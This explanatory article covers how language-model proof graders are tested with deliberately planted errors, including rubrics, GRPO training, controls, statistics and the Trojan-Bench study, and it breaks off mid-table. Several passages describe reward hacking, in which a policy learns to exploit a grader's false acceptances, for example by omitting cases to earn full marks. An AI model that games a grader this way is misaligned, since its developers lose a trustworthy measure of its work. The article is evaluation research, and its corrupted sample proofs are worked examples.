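# Testing mathematical proof graders with deliberately planted errors

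## Proof graders and why errors are planted in proofs

A proof grader is a language model that takes a mathematical problem and a proof written in ordinary mathematical prose, and returns a verdict or a score. Researchers use proof graders to compare how well other models prove theorems. They also use them to train those models, with the grade as the reward, the number that training is designed to increase. Both uses fail if the grader passes bad proofs. One way to test for this is to deliberately put a known flaw, called a planted error, at a chosen place in a correct proof and check whether the grader detects it. The planted error might be a deleted case, a reversed implication, or a flipped sign.

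A few lines of code can check a model's numerical answer against an answer key, but this method does not work for proofs, so they need graders. Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs*, give two reasons: many proof problems have no final answer to compare, and where there is one, a model can reach it by bad reasoning. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, report that models that had learned from final answers alone often wrote invalid proofs and, when checking proofs, often passed ones with obvious logical flaws.

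### What a grader receives and returns

A proof grader always gets the problem and the proof. It may also get a reference solution, which is a correct proof from a trusted source, and a rubric, which lists what earns and loses points. In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026) test graders without these extra materials (Blind) and with them (Full). The grader often returns a whole number from 0 to 7, the scale that the major olympiads use. Some graders use a coarser scale. The one that Shao and colleagues trained returns 1 for a complete and rigorous proof, 0.5 for a sound proof with minor errors or omissions, and 0 for a fatally flawed one, along with a summary of the problems it found.

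Rubrics can be very specific. Ma and colleagues print one for the second problem of the 2025 US olympiad, which asks for a proof that a certain kind of polynomial has a nonreal root. A solution earns one point for reducing the problem to a simpler case, two for a pigeonhole argument, two for showing that two neighbouring coefficients of a smaller polynomial are zero, and two for a lemma that rules this out when all the roots are real and distinct. A flawed lemma caps the score at 5, and a proof that stops after the pigeonhole step gets at most 3. One step concludes from $r_1 b + c = 0$ and $r_2 b + c = 0$ that $b$ and $c$ are both zero. This follows only if $r_1$ and $r_2$ differ, and a proof that never uses the fact that they differ loses a point.

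Giving a model a rubric and a reference solution brings its grades much closer to those of experts. Ma and colleagues had experts grade 435 model-written proofs and compared their scores with those of six models, none newer than 2025. Without a rubric or a reference solution, OpenAI's o3 gave scores that differed from the experts' by an average of 1.68 points out of 7 and were 0.92 points too high on average. With both, the average difference fell to 0.96 points, and the scores were no longer too high on average. All six models scored too high on average when they had only the problem and the proof, GPT-4o by 2.6 points.

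### Whether a proof checker makes graders unnecessary

Mathematicians can also write theorems and proofs as code in Lean, a programming language whose core program, the kernel, checks every step mechanically. *Judge the Spec, Not the Proof* (Miranda, 2026) argues that benchmarks for grading prose proofs therefore measure a skill that will soon be useless. Once someone has faithfully translated an informal theorem into a formal statement, an AI agent can search for a formal proof and the kernel can check the result. The kernel's check doesn't depend on judgment, whereas several model judges can agree and all be wrong. On this view, a judge will only need to decide whether the formal statement expresses the intended theorem, which the benchmarks don't test.

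A lot of mathematics still comes without code that a computer can check. In October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 papers by one of its models. About 45% of them came with some Lean code, according to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, put the share with a complete Lean certificate at 42%. For the rest, a person or a program has to read the prose. OpenAI has since withdrawn three of the papers, none of which had Lean code, over a sign error.

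The Lean code also sometimes omits the paper's main theorem. Xena counts around 38 such cases among 290 results that came with code. One paper announces a proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but the main theorem in its code is one of the paper's corollaries. For many of the other results, nobody had systematically checked by November that the formal statement matches the informal one, though the post gives no reason to expect mismatches.

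Miranda's argument also has a gap. The procedure formalizes the statement and lets an agent find its own proof, which settles whether the theorem is true but not whether the prose argument is sound. People often write bad proofs of true theorems, so anyone who wants a model to write sound prose needs to judge the prose itself. Doing that in Lean would require translating the argument step by step, which Ma and colleagues called brittle and extremely challenging in 2025. That assessment is now dated, since Anthropic has formalized a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, although the code ran to 13 million lines and the Xena post's author could compile it only on a borrowed machine with 96 cores.

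So the objection will probably become stronger, though perhaps not as quickly as it could. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) sympathize with that goal but worry that a rushed effort would do lasting damage. Planted errors could also test how well a judge does the job that Miranda leaves to it. The Xena post contains a suitable example, a Lean version of Fermat's Last Theorem that allows the variables to be zero. The statement looks right and compiles, but it is false because $0^3 + 0^3 = 0^3$.

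### How a grade trains a model

Researchers call the model in training the policy. Here, the policy writes proofs. In each round of training, it writes several proofs for the same problem, the grader scores each one, and the training algorithm adjusts the policy's parameters to make higher-scored proofs more likely and lower-scored ones less likely. The process then repeats with other problems. In *QED-Nano*, for instance, Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on 16 proofs per problem, with a second model scoring them from 0 to 7.

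The common algorithm is Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO. It judges each proof only against the other proofs of the same problem. Write $m$ for the mean of the scores in a group and $s$ for their standard deviation. A proof that the grader scores $x$ then has the advantage

$$A = \frac{x - m}{s}$$

Training makes proofs with a positive advantage more likely and proofs with a negative advantage less likely. If all the scores in a group are equal, the numerator of every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from that problem.

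If four proofs in a group score 7, 3, 1 and 1, the mean is 3 and the standard deviation is about 2.45, so the advantages are +1.63, 0, −0.82 and −0.82. But suppose the 7 was a mistake, and that proof deserved a 1 because it rests on a false lemma. With the right scores (1, 3, 1, 1), the incomplete but honest proof worth 3 points would have had an advantage of +1.73, and the other three −0.58 each. The grader's one mistake pushes the policy towards the false lemma and cancels the push towards the best proof in the group.

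### Why false acceptances matter more in training

A grader makes a false acceptance when it passes a flawed proof as correct, and a false rejection when it fails a correct proof. The false acceptance rate is the share of flawed proofs that pass, and the false rejection rate is the share of correct proofs that fail. If proofs are scored from 0 to 7, someone first has to choose a pass mark. Developers can lower one rate by letting the other rise. In *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (2026), requiring unanimous agreement among several gradings made acceptances more trustworthy, while a majority vote let more of the correct proofs through.

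In a one-off evaluation, passing a flawed proof and failing a correct one do about the same harm. Each adds one wrong grade to the results and leaves the proofs unchanged. If a grader passes a tenth of the flawed proofs, the model being evaluated looks somewhat better than it is, but anyone who knows that rate can correct for it.

During training, the proofs change in response to the grader's marks. A policy that gets a high score for skipping a hard step will skip it more often, so the grader will see more such proofs, and a rate measured on earlier proofs will no longer describe the ones it now grades. Xu, He and colleagues (2026), in *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards*, write that false positives become "attractors" of training once they serve as rewards. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, work out the mathematics for an idealized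 verifier that never rejects a correct response. For this verifier, training raises the total probability of acceptance, regardless of whether the accepted responses are right or wrong. Accepted errors also influence the policy in proportion to their share of accepted responses, so growth in that share tends to reinforce itself, although a second term in their equation can oppose this effect and even outweigh it. The result can be reward hacking, in which the policy raises its reward without getting better at the intended task.

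False rejections also do damage, because they push the policy away from correct work. But the policy can often avoid them by writing correct proofs in another form that the grader accepts. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, built both kinds of mistake into a checker for arithmetic problems. When the checker rejected correct answers in a particular format, training was slower but reached about the same level. When it accepted wrong answers that followed a learnable pattern, training stalled or collapsed.

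The asymmetry seems to depend on that pattern. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment on grade-school word problems in which random false rejections hurt more than random false acceptances. A policy cannot learn to trigger random errors. Language models' errors are not random, though, and tend to be false acceptances. Xu and colleagues had two small models check their own answers to olympiad problems. When the models reported an error, they were right at least 95% of the time, but they reported only 9 to 13% of the wrong answers, and nearly half of the answers they accepted were wrong.

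Moya and colleagues prove that watching a training run cannot, in general, reveal whether the grader has accepted incorrect responses. A complete record of the prompts, the responses and the grader's labels looks the same whether all the accepted responses are correct or some are not. Telling these cases apart requires information about correctness from outside the grader.

### Where flawed proofs come from

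Proofs with flaws that somebody has already located are one source of such information. Researchers can pay experts to mark proofs written by models, but this is slow, and the experts do not always agree. Ma and colleagues assigned 41% of their proofs to more than one marker, and the markers came within a point of each other 87.5% of the time. Researchers also cannot choose which errors the models make, so to test whether a grader catches missing cases, they have to wait for a model to miss one. Ospanov and colleagues planted errors so that they could control the type and severity of each flaw. They started from correct solutions to the 2025 US olympiad and added mistakes that should lose a chosen number of points. Even with planted errors, the correct mark is less certain than the flaw. Two annotators gave exactly the same score to only 58% of the 48 resulting proofs.

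Planted errors are one of four sources of flawed proofs, and the sources differ in what picks the flaw. Go back to the step in the polynomial proof that works only because $r_1$ and $r_2$ differ. If a researcher deletes the reason from a correct proof, the gap is a planted error. If a model or a student tries to write a correct proof and forgets the reason, it is a natural error. If somebody rewrites the passage until a grader stops objecting, or tries fifty flawed versions and keeps the one that passes, it is an adversarial error. And if a policy omits such reasons now and then at the start of training, gets full marks for it, and by the end omits them all the time, it is a policy-found error. The words on the page could be identical in all four cases. (Ospanov and colleagues call their corrupted proofs adversarial, but a marking scheme picked those flaws and no grader's verdict did, so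 by this division they are planted.)

Someone about to train a policy cares most about the errors the policy will find, but nobody has those errors before training. Planted errors are easy to produce and available from the start. The central question is whether a grader that does well on planted errors will remain reliable when a policy is learning to raise the score the grader gives it.

A grader that overlooks missing cases when a researcher removes them will presumably also overlook them when a policy leaves them out, so a bad result on planted errors ought to be a warning. A good result is harder to interpret, because the researcher tests only the kinds of flaw that came to mind, while in training the policy writes many thousands of proofs and whatever scores well is reinforced. Egashira and colleagues saw training collapse with a checker whose false acceptance rate was very low at the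 start. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, conclude from a survey of 58 studies that accuracy measured before training is a poor guide to robustness during it, although they add that no one has directly measured, in training, how far such tests understate the problem. Shao and colleagues retrained their grader between rounds because the improving policy kept producing proofs whose flaws the grader could miss in a single reading.

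## How a planted-error test is built and scored

Take the theorem that 6 divides $n^3 - n$ for every integer $n$. A complete proof takes five lines:

1. $n^3 - n = n(n^2 - 1) = (n-1)\,n\,(n+1)$.
2. One of the neighbours $n-1$ and $n$ is even, so 2 divides the product.
3. If $n = 3k$, then 3 divides $n$. If $n = 3k+1$, then 3 divides $n-1$. If $n = 3k+2$, then 3 divides $n+1$. In all three cases 3 divides the product.
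4. Lemma: if $2 \mid m$ and $3 \mid m$ (2 and 3 both divide $m$), then $6 \mid m$. This holds because $m = 3m - 2m$, and 6 divides both $3m$ and $2m$.
5. By the lemma with $m = n^3 - n$, 6 divides $n^3 - n$.

Here are four ways to break it.

| Edit | What the proof now says | Why the argument fails |
|---|---|---|
| Drop a case | Line 3 treats only $n = 3k$ and $n = 3k+1$ | Nothing covers $n = 2, 5, 8, \dots$ |
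| Use a false lemma | If $a$ and $b$ both divide $m$, then $ab$ divides $m$ | 4 and 6 divide 12, but 24 does not |
| Change a sign | $n^3 - n = (n-1)\,n\,(n-1)$ | At $n = 2$ the left side is 6 and the right side is 2 |
| Argue from the converse | Every multiple of 6 is divisible by 2 and 3. Since $n^3 - n$ is divisible by 2 and 3, it is a multiple of 6 | The same reasoning would make 6 a multiple of 12, because every multiple of 12 is divisible by 2 and 3, and so is 6 |

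The theorem stays true whichever edit the tester makes, so a grader that judges only the conclusion passes all four corrupted proofs. The last one is especially awkward, because each of its statements is true and the only mistake is the word "since". (Software engineers have long planted bugs in programs to see whether their tests fail, under the name of mutation testing.)

### Choosing a source and making the edit

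The source proof must be correct before an error is planted in it. If it already contains a mistake, a grader may report that mistake instead, and the tester will record a miss because the report doesn't match the planted error. For this reason, Xi, Rao and colleagues (2025), in *FLAWS*, planted errors in machine-learning papers that had passed peer review, though peer review is a fairly weak guarantee of correctness. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) has a stronger guarantee for some of its proofs because a theorem-proving program wrote them, so they were correct by construction before random errors were added.

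The source should also be new to the grader. Xi and colleagues used only papers first posted after January 2025, to lower the chance that a model had been trained on the original. By that standard, the example above would be a poor choice for a real test because its proof is in many textbooks.

People can plant the errors by hand, but large tests usually use language models. Nguyen, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems*, split the work into stages. A program lists the places in a paper where an error could go, such as equations and proofs. A language model picks some of them, writes the replacement text and explains why it is wrong. A second program discards replacements that overlap or change nothing, and a second model discards those that look like typos or aren't errors. The remaining replacements then go into the paper.

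Most edits disturb later lines, so the tester has to decide whether to change those lines too. With the changed sign, the product in line 1 no longer has a factor $n+1$, yet line 3 relies on one. If the tester leaves line 3 alone, a grader can catch the error from the mismatch without multiplying out the product. Changing line 3 to match would add a second false statement, that 3 divides $n-1$ when $n = 3k+2$, and the tester's record of the error would have to include both. The dropped case is easier to hide. If line 3 still ends with "in all three cases", a grader can catch the error by counting the cases, but changing the phrase to "in every case" removes that clue. Xi and colleagues let the model change several passages to keep one error consistent, then asked it to list every other passage that the error affected.

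Planted errors also tend to be too easy at first. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026) describes planting 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The first set was so basic that models found them immediately. Deleting text worked better than inserting mistakes. For example, one later edit removes the sentence that explains how the researchers calculated their main measure.

Xi and colleagues filtered out easy errors. They asked the model that had written each error whether it was too easy, then had the same model search the altered paper, and threw out any error it found. Of GPT 5's 9,154 errors, 632 survived all the filters. The resulting test is hard. But when a model's verdicts decide which errors stay in, the errors are adversarial for that model, so its detection rate on them is a poor measure of how often it catches such errors in general. It seems better to keep the easy errors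 and label them, as *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues, 2026) does with three levels of severity. In mathematics, these range from a flipped sign on a minor term to an equation whose physical dimensions make no sense.

### Checking that the edit does harm

Some edits that look destructive leave the proof sound. Suppose the proof had begun by noting that replacing $n$ by $-n$ only changes the sign of $n^3 - n$. If $n = 3k+2$, then $-n = 3(-k-1)+1$, so the case $n = 3k+1$ already covers this one, and deleting the last case only shortens the proof. A sign change can be nearly as harmless. Writing $n(n^2+1)$ for the middle expression in line 1 makes the equation false, but no later line uses that expression, and most markers would treat it as a minor slip. A grader that passes these proofs is arguably right, but a careless tester will record a missed error.

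The tester can confirm many planted errors by checking a specific number. Setting $n = 2$ shows that the changed factorization is wrong, 12 is a counterexample to the false lemma, and $n = 2$ falls outside the two cases left after the deletion. The argument from the converse contains no false statement, so the tester instead looks for an argument of the same form with a false conclusion, like the one about 6 and 12 in the table.

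A computer can do part of this if the proofs are in Lean. In *FormalRewardBench*, Ulusan, Akbudak and colleagues (2026) pair correct Lean proofs with incorrect ones. For four of their five kinds of error, they require Lean to accept the correct proof and reject the incorrect one. (The fifth kind replaces the proof with Python code, which Lean can't read.) They still had to filter out proofs that failed for trivial reasons, such as a misplaced symbol.

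When errors are planted in prose, someone has to read a sample of the edits to check that they are real errors. Nguyen and colleagues read 40 of their edits and judged 33 to be real errors, 2 not to be errors and 5 to be ambiguous. Xi and colleagues found real errors in 53 of 59 edits by Gemini 2.5 Pro and 57 of 59 by GPT 5. The remaining edits restated an assumption, reframed a simplification or pointed out a limitation that the paper already had.

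If only 33 of 40 edits are clearly errors, a perfect grader might reject 82.5% of the edited texts, and a grader that rejects all 40 has rejected some sound ones. The tester therefore has to remove all but the validly corrupted proofs before computing the detection rate.

### Grading blind, with controls

The grader's prompt should not hint that someone has edited the proof or indicate how many proofs in the set are flawed. The grader should also see each version in a fresh session, because it could otherwise find the planted error by comparing the two.

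A reference solution can also reveal the planted error. This is a risk in the Full condition of Ospanov and colleagues, who made their corrupted proofs from reference solutions. If the grader gets the same reference solution, it can find the edit by comparing two nearly identical proofs. It will rarely be able to do this in training, where the policy writes its own proofs. A tester could avoid the problem by using a reference solution with a different method. For the example, a proof by induction would work because going from $n$ to $n+1$ increases $n^3 - n$ by $3n(n+1)$, which is always a multiple of 6.

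A grader that rejects every proof would get full marks on a test made up only of corrupted proofs, so the test also needs controls, starting with the unedited source proofs. Tests of AI reviewers for research papers have often left out such controls. Zubeldia and colleagues compare eleven earlier systems and benchmarks, and only one of them fully measured false alarms on clean papers. In their own test, each system reviews one clean copy and three corrupted copies of every paper. Complaints about a clean copy may be justified, so they check each definite complaint before counting it as a false alarm. Most systems had false-alarm rates below 10%, and complaints about mathematics were the main source of false alarms.

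Unedited controls can't reveal whether a grader is reacting to the flaw or to something else about the text. In *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection*, Mahdavi, Kisacanin and colleagues (2025) show how well a grader can do using superficial cues alone. On one collection of human-graded proofs, they tried a rule that calls a proof correct if its text contains a row of three hyphens and the problem doesn't contain the word "triangle", and incorrect otherwise. The rule was right 65% of the time, compared with 61% for GPT-4.1. It worked because models often got geometry wrong, and because the OpenAI models that wrote many of the correct proofs often separated sections with hyphens.

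Pairing each corrupted proof with its own original removes cues like these, since both versions have the same topic and much the same layout. The edit may still leave traces, such as a change of style where a model rewrote a sentence. To measure their effect, the tester adds controls in which the same editor rewrites the same passage but keeps the mathematics sound. In the example, the editor could list the three cases in another order, or correctly state the lemma for any $a$ and $b$ with no common factor. If the grader rejects these controls more often than the unedited proofs, some of its apparent detections are reactions to the rewording.

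The controls also allow a correction. Suppose that a grader rejects 20% of clean proofs and 80% of corrupted ones. It would have rejected some of the corrupted proofs anyway. Write $g$ for the share of clean proofs that it rejects, $R$ for the share of corrupted proofs that it rejects, and $d$ for the chance that the planted error triggers a rejection when nothing else does. If groundless complaints are equally common in both groups and unrelated to the planted error, then

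$$R = g + (1-g)\,d, \qquad\text{so}\qquad d = \frac{R-g}{1-g} = \frac{0.80-0.20}{1-0.20} = 0.75.$$

The corrected rate is 75%. A grader that rejects 80% of all proofs, with or without planted errors, gets a corrected rate of zero. If the grader in the example also rejects 30% of the reworded controls, they are the fairer baseline, and the corrected rate drops to $(0.80-0.30)/0.70$, or about 71%. The correction assumes that groundless complaints are equally common in the baseline proofs and the proofs with planted errors. This can fail if, for instance, most of those complaints concern long case analyses, because deleting a case may make them rarer.

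### Rejecting a proof and naming its flaw

A grader may correctly reject the proof with the missing case, but for the wrong reason, because it judges the lemma too brief. This matters in training because the policy could expand the lemma, still omit the case, and get full marks. So the tester should ask for the verdict and the flaw separately. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* does this with two fields in the grader's output, one for whether the proof is correct and one describing any error.

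In *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?*, Naik, Shabadi and colleagues (2026) ran a small open model, GPT-OSS-20B, with twelve prompts on 140 flawed proofs written by models. It detected errors in 137 of them, but only 85.4% of those detections matched the recorded error. In some of the mismatches, the grader may have found a different, real error, since a model-written proof can contain more than one. A mismatch is much easier to interpret when the error was planted in a sound proof.

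The tester then has to decide whether a comment such as "the case analysis is incomplete" counts as finding the missing case $n = 3k+2$. Nguyen and colleagues do this in two stages. A program first checks that the reviewer has quoted the altered passage, allowing for small differences. A language model then rates how well the explanation fits the planted error from 1 to 5, with 3 as the pass mark. The first stage works less well for deletions, because a missing case leaves nothing to quote and the tester would have to accept a quotation from the surrounding lines. Zubeldia and colleagues have three models from different companies vote on every match. The three agreed 93.5% of the time, but the comparison with a human annotator covered only one paper.

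A grader could also succeed by flagging everything. Xi and colleagues prevent this by allowing at most ten quotations per paper, none longer than the longest passage affected by the error. People who checked a sample agreed with 91% of the successes that the automatic matching had counted.

A grader can also describe the flaw correctly, call it minor and pass the proof. Suppose that out of 100 corrupted proofs, a grader rejects 65 for the right reason and 15 for another reason, passes 5 after naming the flaw, and passes the other 15 without identifying it. Its detection rate is 70% (65 + 5) and its false acceptance rate is 20% (5 + 15). Since the reward comes from the verdict, the false acceptance rate is closer to how often a policy would be rewarded for a flawed proof. The detection rate is a better guide to whether the verdicts will stay accurate when the proofs change.

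### What the sample size allows

Suppose that a grader finds the planted error in 48 of 50 proofs. The textbook 95% interval around 96% runs from 91% to 101%, which is impossible. The Wilson interval avoids this. With $\hat p$ for the observed rate, $n$ for the number of proofs and $z = 1.96$, its ends are

$$\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}.$$

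For 48 out of 50, this gives 86.5% to 98.9%, so the grader might miss as few as 1.1% of planted errors or as many as 13.5%. The uncertainty grows quickly when the tester looks at each kind of error separately. If 12 of the 50 proofs have a missing case and both of the grader's misses are among them, it has found 10 of 12, and the interval for missing cases is 55% to 95%.

A grader with a perfect score may still miss errors. If it misses each planted error with probability $q$, it catches all 100 in a test with probability $(1-q)^{100}$. This probability falls to 5% when $q$ is about 3%, so a perfect score on 100 errors is still compatible with a miss rate near 3%. At that rate, the grader would pass about 300 of 10,000 proofs that contain the flaw. Lowering the upper limit on the miss rate to 0.1% takes about 3,000 planted errors with no misses.

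Comparing two graders takes fewer proofs if both read the same ones. McNemar's test uses only the proofs on which they differ. Suppose grader A detects the planted error in 85 of 100 proofs and grader B detects it in 77. If A found every error that B found and 8 more, they differ on 8 proofs. For equally good graders, this would be like 8 coin tosses all landing the same way, which has a probability of 0.008. If instead A alone found 12 errors and B alone found 4, the scores are the same, but the probability of a split at least that lopsided is 0.077, so the 8-point gap is much less convincing.

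These calculations treat every corrupted proof as an independent trial. But four corruptions of one source proof aren't independent, since a grader that is weak on the topic may miss all four. Zubeldia and colleagues planted up to twelve errors in each paper, so they resampled whole papers at random with replacement, recomputed the result, and repeated this 2,000 times. To compare two systems, they resampled the difference between the systems' scores on the same papers, and called it significant if the resampling gave less than a 5% probability that its sign would reverse.

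Some tests, including the Trojan-Bench of Ospanov and colleagues, give each corrupted proof a target grade. A common measure of agreement is then quadratic weighted kappa:

$$\kappa = 1 - \frac{\sum_{i,j} w_{ij}\,O_{ij}}{\sum_{i,j} w_{ij}\,E_{ij}}, \qquad w_{ij} = \frac{(i-j)^2}{(N-1)^2}.$$

Here $O_{ij}$ is the share of proofs with target grade $i$ and actual grade $j$, $E_{ij}$ is the share expected if the two sets of grades were unrelated, and $N$ is the number of possible grades (8 on a scale from 0 to 7). Because the difference between grades is squared, a four-point disagreement counts sixteen times as much as a one-point one. Perfect agreement gives 1 and chance agreement gives 0. Ospanov and colleagues cite a guideline from educational testing that treats 0.70 as acceptable for automated scoring, and their two human annotators reached 0.76.

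Suppose the clean proof and its four corrupted versions, in the order of the table, have target grades of 7, 4, 5, 2 and 6, and a grader gives them 7, 4, 7, 3 and 7. The average squared disagreement is 1.2. Shuffling the grader's scores among the five proofs would give 6.64 on average, so kappa is $1 - 1.2/6.64$, or 0.82. (A grader that gives 7 to all five gets exactly 0.) Kappa is high here even though the grader gave full marks to the false lemma and to the argument from the converse. Kappa also treats grades that are too high the same as grades that are too low, so it helps to report the average signed difference too, which here is 0.8 points too high.

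Ulusan and colleagues use a measure that would have revealed the problem. In one of their two settings, a grader succeeds on a pair only if it scores the correct proof above the incorrect one. The grader with a kappa of 0.82 fails on two of its four pairs by this measure. This may be the more relevant result for training with GRPO, since a tie does not move the policy towards the correct proof.

### Graders that contradict themselves

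Graders don't always give the same proof the same verdict. To measure consistency, Naik and colleagues had six models judge olympiad proofs three times each with the same prompt, and counted how often all three verdicts agreed. They also measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of correct proofs that a model passes and the share of flawed proofs that it rejects. Smaller open models came within about 10% of GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro in balanced accuracy, but were up to 25% less consistent.

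A detection rate of 70% from single readings can therefore arise in two ways. The grader may always catch the error in 70 proofs out of 100 and never in the other 30, or it may catch each of the 100 errors seven times out of ten. Reading every proof three times and passing it only if all three verdicts are favourable cuts the misses from 30% to 2.7% in the second case, but makes no difference in the first. This rule also rejects more clean proofs. If a grader wrongly rejects clean proofs at random 20% of the time, only 51% of them will pass all three readings. Repeated readings don't increase the sample size for the Wilson interval, so 50 proofs read three times each still count as 50.

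The prompt matters even more. Naik and colleagues tried three published grading prompts, and the choice changed GPT-5.2's balanced accuracy by as much as 27.3 points. The worst prompt demanded strict step-by-step checking. It brought false acceptances close to zero for most models, but it also made them reject many correct proofs. In a later experiment, the same model gave opposite verdicts on 51% of problems when given a prompt for strict grading and a prompt for finding false lemmas. The lemma prompt might well catch the false lemma in the $n^3 - n$ proof and pass the missing case. A planted-error test therefore evaluates a model together with its prompt and voting rule, and a result for one combination may not carry over to the one developers use in training.

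Naik and colleagues also looked at how graders come to pass flawed proofs. Sometimes the grader repeats the flawed step and approves it. Sometimes it fills in a missing argument and credits the author with it, as happened with an incomplete case analysis. The argument from the converse seems especially likely to be passed this way, because any capable model can supply the correct lemma. One of their prompts makes use of this tendency by telling the model to repair the proof and to mark the original as incorrect if it needed any repairs.

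Combining prompts made grading more consistent. The final grader makes twelve calls with eight different prompts and passes a proof if at least eight calls approve it. On one set of proofs, this raised the share of unchanged verdicts for the small model Qwen3.5-35B from 76.8% to 92.0%. Repeating the best single prompt twelve times did less well.

### Stricter or more discerning

A grader can catch more planted errors simply by rejecting more proofs, without getting any better at telling sound proofs from flawed ones. Mahdavi and colleagues saw something like this when they trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to grade proofs, rewarding it whenever its verdict matched a human one. On competition proofs the model appeared to improve greatly. Its F1 score, which combines precision (the share of accepted proofs that are correct) with recall (the share of correct proofs that are accepted),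 rose from 37 to 69.

They also tested it on equal numbers of right and wrong solutions to problems with a numerical answer. Precision rose from 60% to 63%, which is within the normal variation between runs, while recall fell from 67% to 17%. These figures imply that the model's acceptance rate for wrong solutions fell from about 44% to 10%. A test without controls would show the rejection rate for wrong solutions rising from 56% to 90%. With the correction for rejected right solutions, the improvement is only from about 34% to 40%.

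Mahdavi and colleagues suspect that the model mostly learned to spot stylistic faults, such as missing justifications, and became better calibrated, but didn't get better at reasoning about the mathematics. The evidence isn't conclusive, because a right answer can rest on bad reasoning, and some of the new rejections may have been deserved. Planted errors could help settle this, because the unedited proofs are known to be sound. If the trained model rejected most of those as well as the edited ones, it would be hard to argue that it can tell sound proofs from flawed ones.

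## Experiments with chosen types of error

A grader that catches almost every flipped sign but few missing cases will do well on a test full of flipped signs, and a policy trained against it may learn to leave out cases. A separate detection rate for each type of error is therefore more useful than an overall rate. Few experiments report rates by type, and most of those plant errors in something other than olympiad proofs.

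### Errors matched to a marking scheme

Trojan-Bench, a set of 48 solutions that Ospanov and colleagues made from the 2025 US olympiad, is the test closest to everyday proof grading. For each problem, they matched the parts of the reference solution to the lines of the marking scheme, drew a target grade at random, and put errors in the parts whose points the proof had to lose. Errors in fundamental parts lose more points. In a problem about sharing out cupcakes, for example, a wrong definition near the start also loses points for the later steps that rely on it.

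The 48 solutions contain 71 errors: 27 logical gaps, 18 misapplied theorems, 12 conceptual errors (such as a wrong construction or a misread problem), 8 computational slips and 6 incomplete justifications, where the argument is correct but not all its conditions are explained. Many solutions must therefore contain more than one error. Another six entries are labelled "none". Logical gaps are the most common, partly because they were easy to control and partly because the category is wide enough to include most unjustified claims.

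Ospanov and colleagues give the graders' results only for the whole set. Even a breakdown by type of error would give only imprecise detection rates for the rarer types. If a grader caught 4 of the 8 computational slips, for example, the 95% confidence interval for its detection rate would run from 22% to 78%.

The study also measures agreement on grades rather than the rate of error detection. Its main measure is quadratic weighted kappa. A grader could find every planted error and still have a low kappa if it deducted five points where the marking scheme deducts two. A grader could also miss every one-point slip with little effect on its kappa.

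The two human experts, whose kappa was 0.76, had the reference solution and the marking scheme. With the same materials, every model's kappa was below 0.70, even when Ospanov and colleagues took the most common of 16 grades. Without the materials, the best model reached 0.53. That figure isn't quite comparable with the experts' 0.76, because a grader without the marking scheme has to guess how many points to deduct for each flaw. The average size of the models' errors was about two points with or without the materials, so the materials mainly helped the models rank the proofs correctly. The newest models in the study date from spring 2026.

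### How a rubric can hide a planted error

Fourteen models graded both with and without the reference solution and rubric. On average, their marks were 1.48 points too high with these materials and 0.51 points too low without them. (An appendix to the paper reverses these results, but the definition in the main text and the worked examples show that the marks were too high with the rubric.) Ma and colleagues had found the opposite with six older models, whose marks were too high without these materials.

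The way the proofs were made probably explains part of the difference. A corrupted copy of the reference solution follows the same outline and names the same theorems, so almost every line of the rubric has matching text in the proof. One of the cupcake proofs deserved 0 points. Without the rubric, Kimi-K2.5 gave it an average of 0.69 points and flagged its graph as the wrong one. With the rubric, it gave the proof 7 points in all 16 attempts and described the same graph as a viable reformulation.

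Ospanov and colleagues chose that example because it has the largest gap in the study. They attribute the problem to smaller models, which check each line of the rubric separately and don't account for an early mistake when grading later steps. But Gemini 3 Pro, a much stronger model, did something similar with a cupcake proof that also deserved 0. It deducted points for the wrong definition, gave full credit for the later steps that depended on it, and most often gave the proof a 6. In another proof, it labeled an off-by-one index a typo and gave 7 points every time, while the experts gave 5.

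These results are relevant to the concern that a grader could find a planted error just by comparing the proof with its reference solution. The models had everything they needed for that comparison, but many seem either not to have made it or to have accepted the difference they found.

Having Gemini 3 Pro grade each proof repeatedly didn't help, because it gave much the same grade each time. Ospanov and colleagues had more success with a method in which the model writes a defence of each grade from 0 to 7, then rates how well each defence holds up against the proof. It rates the promising ones more times. This cut Gemini 3 Pro's average excess from 1.38 points to 0.34 and raised its kappa from 0.45 to 0.63. To defend a 0, the model has to spell out what is wrong with the proof. Some of the gain may simply come from stricter grading, though, since the method picks the lower grade when two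 defences tie.

### Training a grader on planted errors

Planting errors by hand is slow, so Ospanov and colleagues also built a pipeline, TROJAN, that does it with a language model. Claude Opus 4.6 receives the problem, the reference solution, the marking scheme, one human-made example, and the number of points that the corrupted proof should earn on each line of the scheme. It writes the proof, then checks with a separate prompt whether each flaw leads to the intended deduction, and revises the proof if not. The loop ends when the check succeeds twice in a row, or after five rounds.

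This check concerns the intended grade, not what a grader would miss, so the errors still count as planted. The pipeline produced 200 proofs for problems from four competitions. Experts marked 50 of them, and 83% of the intended grades were within a point of the experts' grades.

Ospanov and colleagues then trained two Qwen3.5 models on these proofs and their grades, and tested them on proofs from the 2025 US olympiad:

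| Kappa | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| 9-billion-parameter model, with reference and rubric | 0.02 | 0.35 |
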